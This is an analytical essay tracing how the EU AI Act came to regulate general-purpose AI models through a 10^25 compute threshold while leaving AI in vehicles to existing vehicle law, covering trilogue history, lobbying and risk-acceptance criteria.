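In the Commission's proposal, COM(2021) 206, only Article 84 applied to high-risk AI in vehicles, and it required the Commission to review the Act. Articles 80 and 82 of the proposal already contained the duty, now in Articles 107 and 109, to take the Act's requirements into account.

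*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024) reports that the Commission's proposal addressed models only in a recital, under which suppliers of "pre-trained models", among others, should cooperate "as appropriate" with companies that build AI systems. The Commission mostly had narrow models in mind, such as ones that classify images, and expected the maker of a high-risk system to get the information it needed from its suppliers. It also wanted the strict rules to cover few applications, and its impact assessment estimated that no more than 5% to 15% of all AI applications would be high-risk.

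The Council's presidency rotates among member states every six months. In November 2021 the Slovenian presidency proposed to exclude general-purpose AI explicitly from the Act. In 2022 the French presidency instead proposed to regulate it under its own title. The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, under the Czech presidency. Articles 4a to 4c would have applied some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose AI systems that somebody might use for a high-risk purpose. The Commission would have settled the details later in an implementing act. Kutterer points out that this allowed the governments to avoid an increasingly likely dispute.

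A developer could have avoided these duties if its terms barred customers from every high-risk use on the Act's list, such as sorting job applications or scoring exams. The duties would not have applied even if its model was very good at planning cyberattacks, because planning a cyberattack isn't on the list.

OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days before the Council adopted this position. By January 2023 ChatGPT had more than 100 million users.

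### The Parliament's rules for foundation models

The Parliament was slower, which gave it six months to react. On 14 June 2023 it adopted a position that included Article 28b, on "foundation models", then the usual term for large general-purpose models. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) reproduces the article. Before selling a model, its provider would have had to show that it had identified and reduced the risks it could reasonably foresee, whether to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, to the environment, or to democracy and the rule of law. The provider would also have had to involve independent experts and, according to Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models*, register the model in an EU database.

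Article 28b had no compute threshold, so a start-up with a modest model would have had the same duties as OpenAI. The provider had to document the risks it couldn't mitigate, but the article set no acceptance criterion, meaning a level of remaining risk above which the model had to stay off the market.

### Autumn 2023

The Parliament, the Council and the Commission then negotiated a common text in meetings called trilogues. According to a statement by European AI companies that Hub France IA (2024) published, the Spanish presidency proposed three tiers of rules for discussion at the 24 October trilogue. All foundation models would have transparency duties. Those classed as "very capable" based on computing power would have additional duties, and a separate tier would cover widely used general-purpose systems.

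Two weeks later the presidency proposed how to supervise foundation models. Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023) describes the proposal, which would give the Commission exclusive power to enforce some of the duties and access to models during investigations, and would require adversarial tests of "high-impact" models. Most of this survives in the AI Office's powers and in Article 55.

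The negotiators disagreed about who should define the most powerful models. Taylor Wessing (2023) reports that the Council wanted the Commission to define them in secondary legislation, within 18 months of the Act's entry into force. The Parliament thought the decision too important to delegate and wanted the criteria in the Act. IAPP's *AI Act co-rapporteurs to pitch 'high-impact' criteria* reports that its two lead negotiators, Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei, drafted four criteria with firm thresholds for a meeting on 9 November.

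France, Germany and Italy then objected to the whole approach. In a joint paper of 18 November, they asked for a code of conduct instead of rules in the Act's text (Agence Europe, *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*). They called this "mandatory self regulation" (quoted in Kelly, *European AI startups risk being “regulated out of existence” under EU AI act*). On 29 November, *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* (Kohn and van Neerven, 2023) still treated the outcome as open.

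The last trilogue began on 6 December and ended in agreement on 8 December. The three governments lost on the main point, since the duties are binding and the Commission can fine companies that breach them. But they got a code of practice that companies can use to show compliance. The Parliament got its threshold into the Act, but the Commission can change it later, which preserves part of what the Council wanted.

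Much of the structure came from the EU's recent laws on online platforms. As Kutterer shows, the Digital Services Act already had basic duties for all platforms and further duties on systemic risk for very large ones. The developer's right to argue that its model poses no systemic risk resembles a procedure in the Digital Markets Act that lets a company contest its status as a "gatekeeper". The AI Act presumes that a model has high reach at 10,000 business users, a figure the Digital Markets Act also uses.

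### Where 10^25 came from

Kutterer's analysis relies on a leaked compromise text that the Spanish presidency circulated on 7 December 2023, one day before the agreement. The text contains the threshold of 10^25 operations, which may be somewhat older because the negotiators also worked from Commission proposals that are not public. Algolia's *Article 52a* reproduces the draft article, which became Article 51 when lawmakers renumbered the Act.

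The idea of using computing power entered the negotiations late. Kutterer credits it to the Centre for the Governance of AI and also points to a widely read July 2023 paper on regulating frontier models. That paper gave 10^26 operations as an example of a level above which a model might have dangerous capabilities. In October 2023, an American executive order, since revoked, used 10^26 as the threshold for its reporting duty. Kutterer and The Future Society both report that the thresholds discussed in the EU ranged from 10^21 to 10^26.

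The 16,000 H100 chips in the earlier example would take about two minutes to perform 10^21 operations and almost five months to perform 10^26.

Some outsiders wanted 10^24. Bas (2023), in *RCG Position Paper*, proposed it in October for a think tank on catastrophic risks, on the ground that only seven models exceeded it and that a lower threshold would be harder to enforce. Two days after the agreement the law professor Philipp Hacker called 10^25 too high. Hacker (2023), in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*, argued that 10^24 would also cover GPT-3.5, Claude and Bard, which in his view already showed systemic risks. The Future Society, which also wanted binding rules from 10^24, counted the models that each figure would cover:

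| Threshold | Who suggested or used it | Models above it in late 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Bas, Hacker, The Future Society | 10, from six companies |
| 10^25 | The compromise text of 7 December | 2, one of them unconfirmed |
| 10^26 | The July 2023 paper, the American executive order | None |

These counts suggest why a threshold of 10^25 was attractive. A threshold of 10^26 would have covered no models at first, and one of 10^24 would have included models that were no longer the best. The Future Society estimated GPT-4, the leading model of the time, at about 2.1 × 10^25, roughly twice the threshold. The day after the agreement, Fortune (2023) reported experts as saying that only GPT-4 would automatically qualify.

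The 10^25 figure seems to have come from looking at which models existed and setting the threshold just below the best one. One participant, a Commission official, explained at a press conference on 11 December that the figure was meant to capture the frontier models of the time, according to techcom.pages.dev's *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*, a copy of a TechCrunch report. No public document appears to derive the figure from an estimate of danger. A recital in the final Act calls computation "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and the figure an "initial threshold" (Mishcon de Reya's *Classification of general-purpose AI models as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*).

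Many people following the negotiations were new to the unit used for the 10^25 threshold. The draft article counts total operations, but Fortune, Kutterer and the companies' statement all describe the unit as operations per second, which measures a computer's speed. Reaching 10^25 operations per second would take more than a million clusters of 16,000 H100s.

By July 2024, according to Heim and Koessler, a developer had officially reported one model available in the EU above the threshold of 10^25 operations, Inflection-2, and outsiders estimated that GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and a few others were above it too. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had predicted in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024) that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it expected. He estimated that renting the chips would cost about $10 million for 10^25 operations and $104 million for 10^26. The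 Future Society's figure for 10^25 was €234 million, because it included buying the hardware and paying the staff for a year. A lawmaker who had the larger sum in mind would naturally have expected few companies to reach the threshold.

### Existing vehicle law

One explanation for the two regimes is that lawmakers kept the existing law for vehicles and wrote new law for models because there was none. The documents support this well for vehicles. In the memorandum attached to its proposal, the Commission explained that the Act would not apply directly to products under the older style of product law, and named aviation and cars as examples. Vehicle law also already addressed automation. Regulation 2019/2144, adopted in November 2019, listed the safety requirements that automated vehicles would have to meet, and the Commission was drafting the detailed requirements while the Council was considering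 the AI Act.

The arrangement for vehicles does not seem to have been controversial either. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a presidency note of 24 November, lists twelve topics that still needed a political decision, from police use of AI to fines. Vehicles are not among them. Even Hacker, who wanted much stricter rules for models, singled out the Act's alignment with sectoral law for praise.

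But existing law can't be the whole reason, because medical devices and lifts had EU safety laws too, and the Act's requirements apply directly to AI in those products. Vehicles differed in having both detailed technical rules and approval by a public authority, and a second set of requirements would have been hard to fit into that system. Even so, lawmakers did not have to draw the line there, and its position is still a political choice. In 2026 the Parliament proposed to transfer "all or some" of the remaining sectoral laws to Section B (Council of the EU), and the negotiators moved machinery there.

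There was arguably an existing law for models too. Kutterer cites scholars who thought the Digital Services Act was the right place to regulate them. The negotiators decided otherwise, which was reasonable because that law is about companies that pass on other people's content, whereas a model's developer chooses its training data. But they did include a small version of the vehicle arrangement for very large search engines with a built-in general-purpose model. The search engine's risk management under the Digital Services Act comes first, and under a recital, the corresponding AI Act duties are presumed to be met unless significant systemic risks emerge that the other law doesn't cover. The Commission can overturn this presumption, whereas vehicle makers have a nearly complete exclusion from the AI Act's requirements.

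### The late arrival of general-purpose models

The dates fit the explanation that general-purpose models became prominent too late to be covered in the proposal. The Council settled its position within days of ChatGPT's release and still treated the models as possible components of high-risk systems. The Parliament settled its position six months later and regulated the models themselves.

However, lawmakers knew about such models well before ChatGPT made the subject urgent. OpenAI had released GPT-3 in 2020, ten months before the proposal, and in 2021 the Slovenian presidency thought general-purpose AI important enough to exclude it by name.

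Lateness also doesn't explain why the new rules differ so much from the old ones. Lawmakers in a hurry could have extended the existing high-risk requirements to models, which is roughly what the Council proposed in 2022. *A law for foundation models*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, gives a better reason why that was unsatisfactory. It describes general-purpose models as "undefined and mouldable digital plasticine" to which the product-safety approach can't be applied, and adds that sorting AI by use assumes that a system stays within its category. An engineer can list the ways a lift door might hurt someone because the door has only one function, but the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know whether a customer will use it to write poems or diagnose illnesses.

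Hacker makes an economic argument for regulating the model anyway. If a thousand companies build on the same faulty model, one correction by its developer is cheaper than a thousand corrections by its customers. This argument would have been valid in 2021 too, but it mattered much less then because most companies used models built for particular tasks.

The proposal contained no rules for general-purpose AI models because they arrived late, and the nature of the models explains much of what lawmakers later wrote. Neither factor explains the treatment of vehicles, which the Commission had already left to vehicle law.

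### Pressure from companies and governments

AI developers and several governments pressed for lighter rules. *Byte by byte* (2023), by the lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory, describes a debate on AI regulation "heavily influenced by Big Tech" and calls the trilogues secretive. According to Kelly, the trade association DIGITALEUROPE welcomed the joint paper of France, Germany and Italy and argued that the Act should regulate high-risk uses rather than specific technologies.

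The agreement placed a much lighter burden on most developers than Article 28b of the Parliament's text, which would have required every provider of a foundation model to assess and mitigate risks. It requires this only of providers of models with systemic risk, which at the time meant one or two companies.

Still, the companies wanted different things and did not get everything they asked for. Microsoft (2023) thought the Council's approach would burden many low-risk systems, and in September it welcomed the Parliament's "more targeted approach" of requirements for foundation models. Google (2023) argued in October that any additional tier should depend on a model's performance, but the negotiators chose computing power as the main trigger. The existence of a threshold is poor evidence that lobbyists won, because supporters of strict rules also wanted tiers. Bas argued that narrowing the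 scope to a handful of providers could justify stricter duties for them.

The Future Society's count makes it less likely that the negotiators set the threshold at 10^25 to protect European companies such as Mistral and Aleph Alpha. The six companies with models above 10^24 were Anthropic, Baidu, Google, Inflection, Microsoft and OpenAI. None is European, so a threshold of 10^24 would also have spared the European companies, at least for the moment. A government that looked a year ahead would still have preferred 10^25, and Clark guessed as early as March 2024 that one of Mistral's models had crossed it.

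The main public argument against strict rules was their cost. The Future Society tried to rebut it by estimating that complying with Article 28b would cost about 0.4% of the total investment in a model trained with 10^25 operations, or roughly €1 million, and 1.3% at 10^24. The Future Society was campaigning for binding rules, and its estimate for internal tests at 10^24 covers only five employees for three months, which now looks optimistic. But even if the true cost at 10^25 were five times as high, it would be about 2% of the investment, which would hardly drive a company out of business.

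The evidence of lobbying by carmakers is much thinner. Corporate Europe Observatory's report covers large technology companies, so it neither confirms nor rules out pressure from carmakers. Carmakers had an obvious interest in dealing with a single authority. But the Commission's original proposal already contained the exclusion, so lobbying during the negotiations can at most have protected it. Hannes Snellman's *Art. 102 AI Act* also shows that the same "taken into account" formula applies to tractors, motorcycles, ships' equipment, trains, aircraft and airport security, so if carmakers obtained special treatment, many other industries received it too. Carmakers may still have lobbied the Commission before April 2021, but only its records of meetings from that time could settle whether they did.

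### Road deaths and missing records

The remaining explanation is that road deaths can be counted, but no comparable record existed for systemic risks from AI models. This explanation fits the two numbers very well. The footnote's figure of 10^-7 fatalities per hour rests on accident data. In early 2024, Kutterer found no common method even for defining systemic risk from AI models, and little experience of assessing it in the technology sector.

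The nearest precedent, described by Kutterer, was a study of Russian disinformation prepared for the Commission. The study combined a judgement of how dangerous a message was with a measure of how many people saw it. The more dangerous the message, the smaller the audience it needed to reach a systemic level. This is a sensible way to rank messages on a public platform, but it doesn't give a rate of harm, and most of what a model produces is never public.

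Missing data is probably not the only reason lawmakers set no numerical limit for general-purpose AI models. The Act has no such limit for high-risk AI in lifts or medical devices either, although people can count the injuries those cause. Article 9 requires only that the remaining risk of such a system be "judged to be acceptable".

The vehicle rules also show that regulators can propose a numerical safety target without an accident record. The 2021 draft's target of 10^-9 hazardous errors per hour came from a principle about natural death rates, at a time when Europe had almost no driverless vehicles. Regulators could have proposed a similar figure for AI models, for example by deciding how much a model may add to the yearly risk of a catastrophe. But it might have been hard to check a model against that figure, a difficulty the drafters of the Code of Practice later ran into.

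Finally, the drafts contain no sign that negotiators considered a limit on systemic risk and dropped it for lack of data. Article 28b would have required mitigation but set no limit. Bas came closest to one by proposing to reduce the risks of frontier models to a level "reasonably judged to be acceptable". The phrase closely follows the Act's rule for high-risk systems, and Bas attached no figure to it. The lack of data explains why a number would have been hard to justify, but it does not explain why there are two regimes, because the Commission had separated vehicles from the Act more than a year before it settled on 10^-7.

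### Whether anyone compared the risks

The sources reviewed contain no record of anyone in the negotiations comparing how much danger the EU tolerates from a driverless vehicle with how much it tolerates from an AI model. Those sources are the presidency's cover notes for the trilogues of October and December 2023, the texts of Articles 28b and 52a, the recitals on systemic risk, and the papers by Kutterer, The Future Society, Hacker and Bas. They are a small part of the record, and the trilogues took place behind closed doors, so the comparison may exist in a working paper or in somebody's notes.

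The Future Society compared the two sectors only on cost. It looked at compliance costs in other heavily regulated industries, including vehicle type-approval, and estimated that outside evaluations would cost about €138,000 for a model at 10^25 operations. It did not look at what an approval authority is supposed to find out, though doing so would soon have raised the question of acceptable risk.

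The comparison may never have come up because different people made the two decisions at different times. The Commission's vehicle department prepared the footnote with motor vehicle experts and finished in August 2022, when hardly anyone in Brussels was thinking about chatbots. The compute threshold came out of a political negotiation 16 months later, led on the Commission's side by the department for digital policy. By then the vehicle regulation was public and in force, so the negotiators could have borrowed its method, under which the company defines an acceptance criterion and the law offers an example figure. Instead, they left the whole subject to a future code of practice, whose drafters let companies define their own criterion but did not include an example figure.
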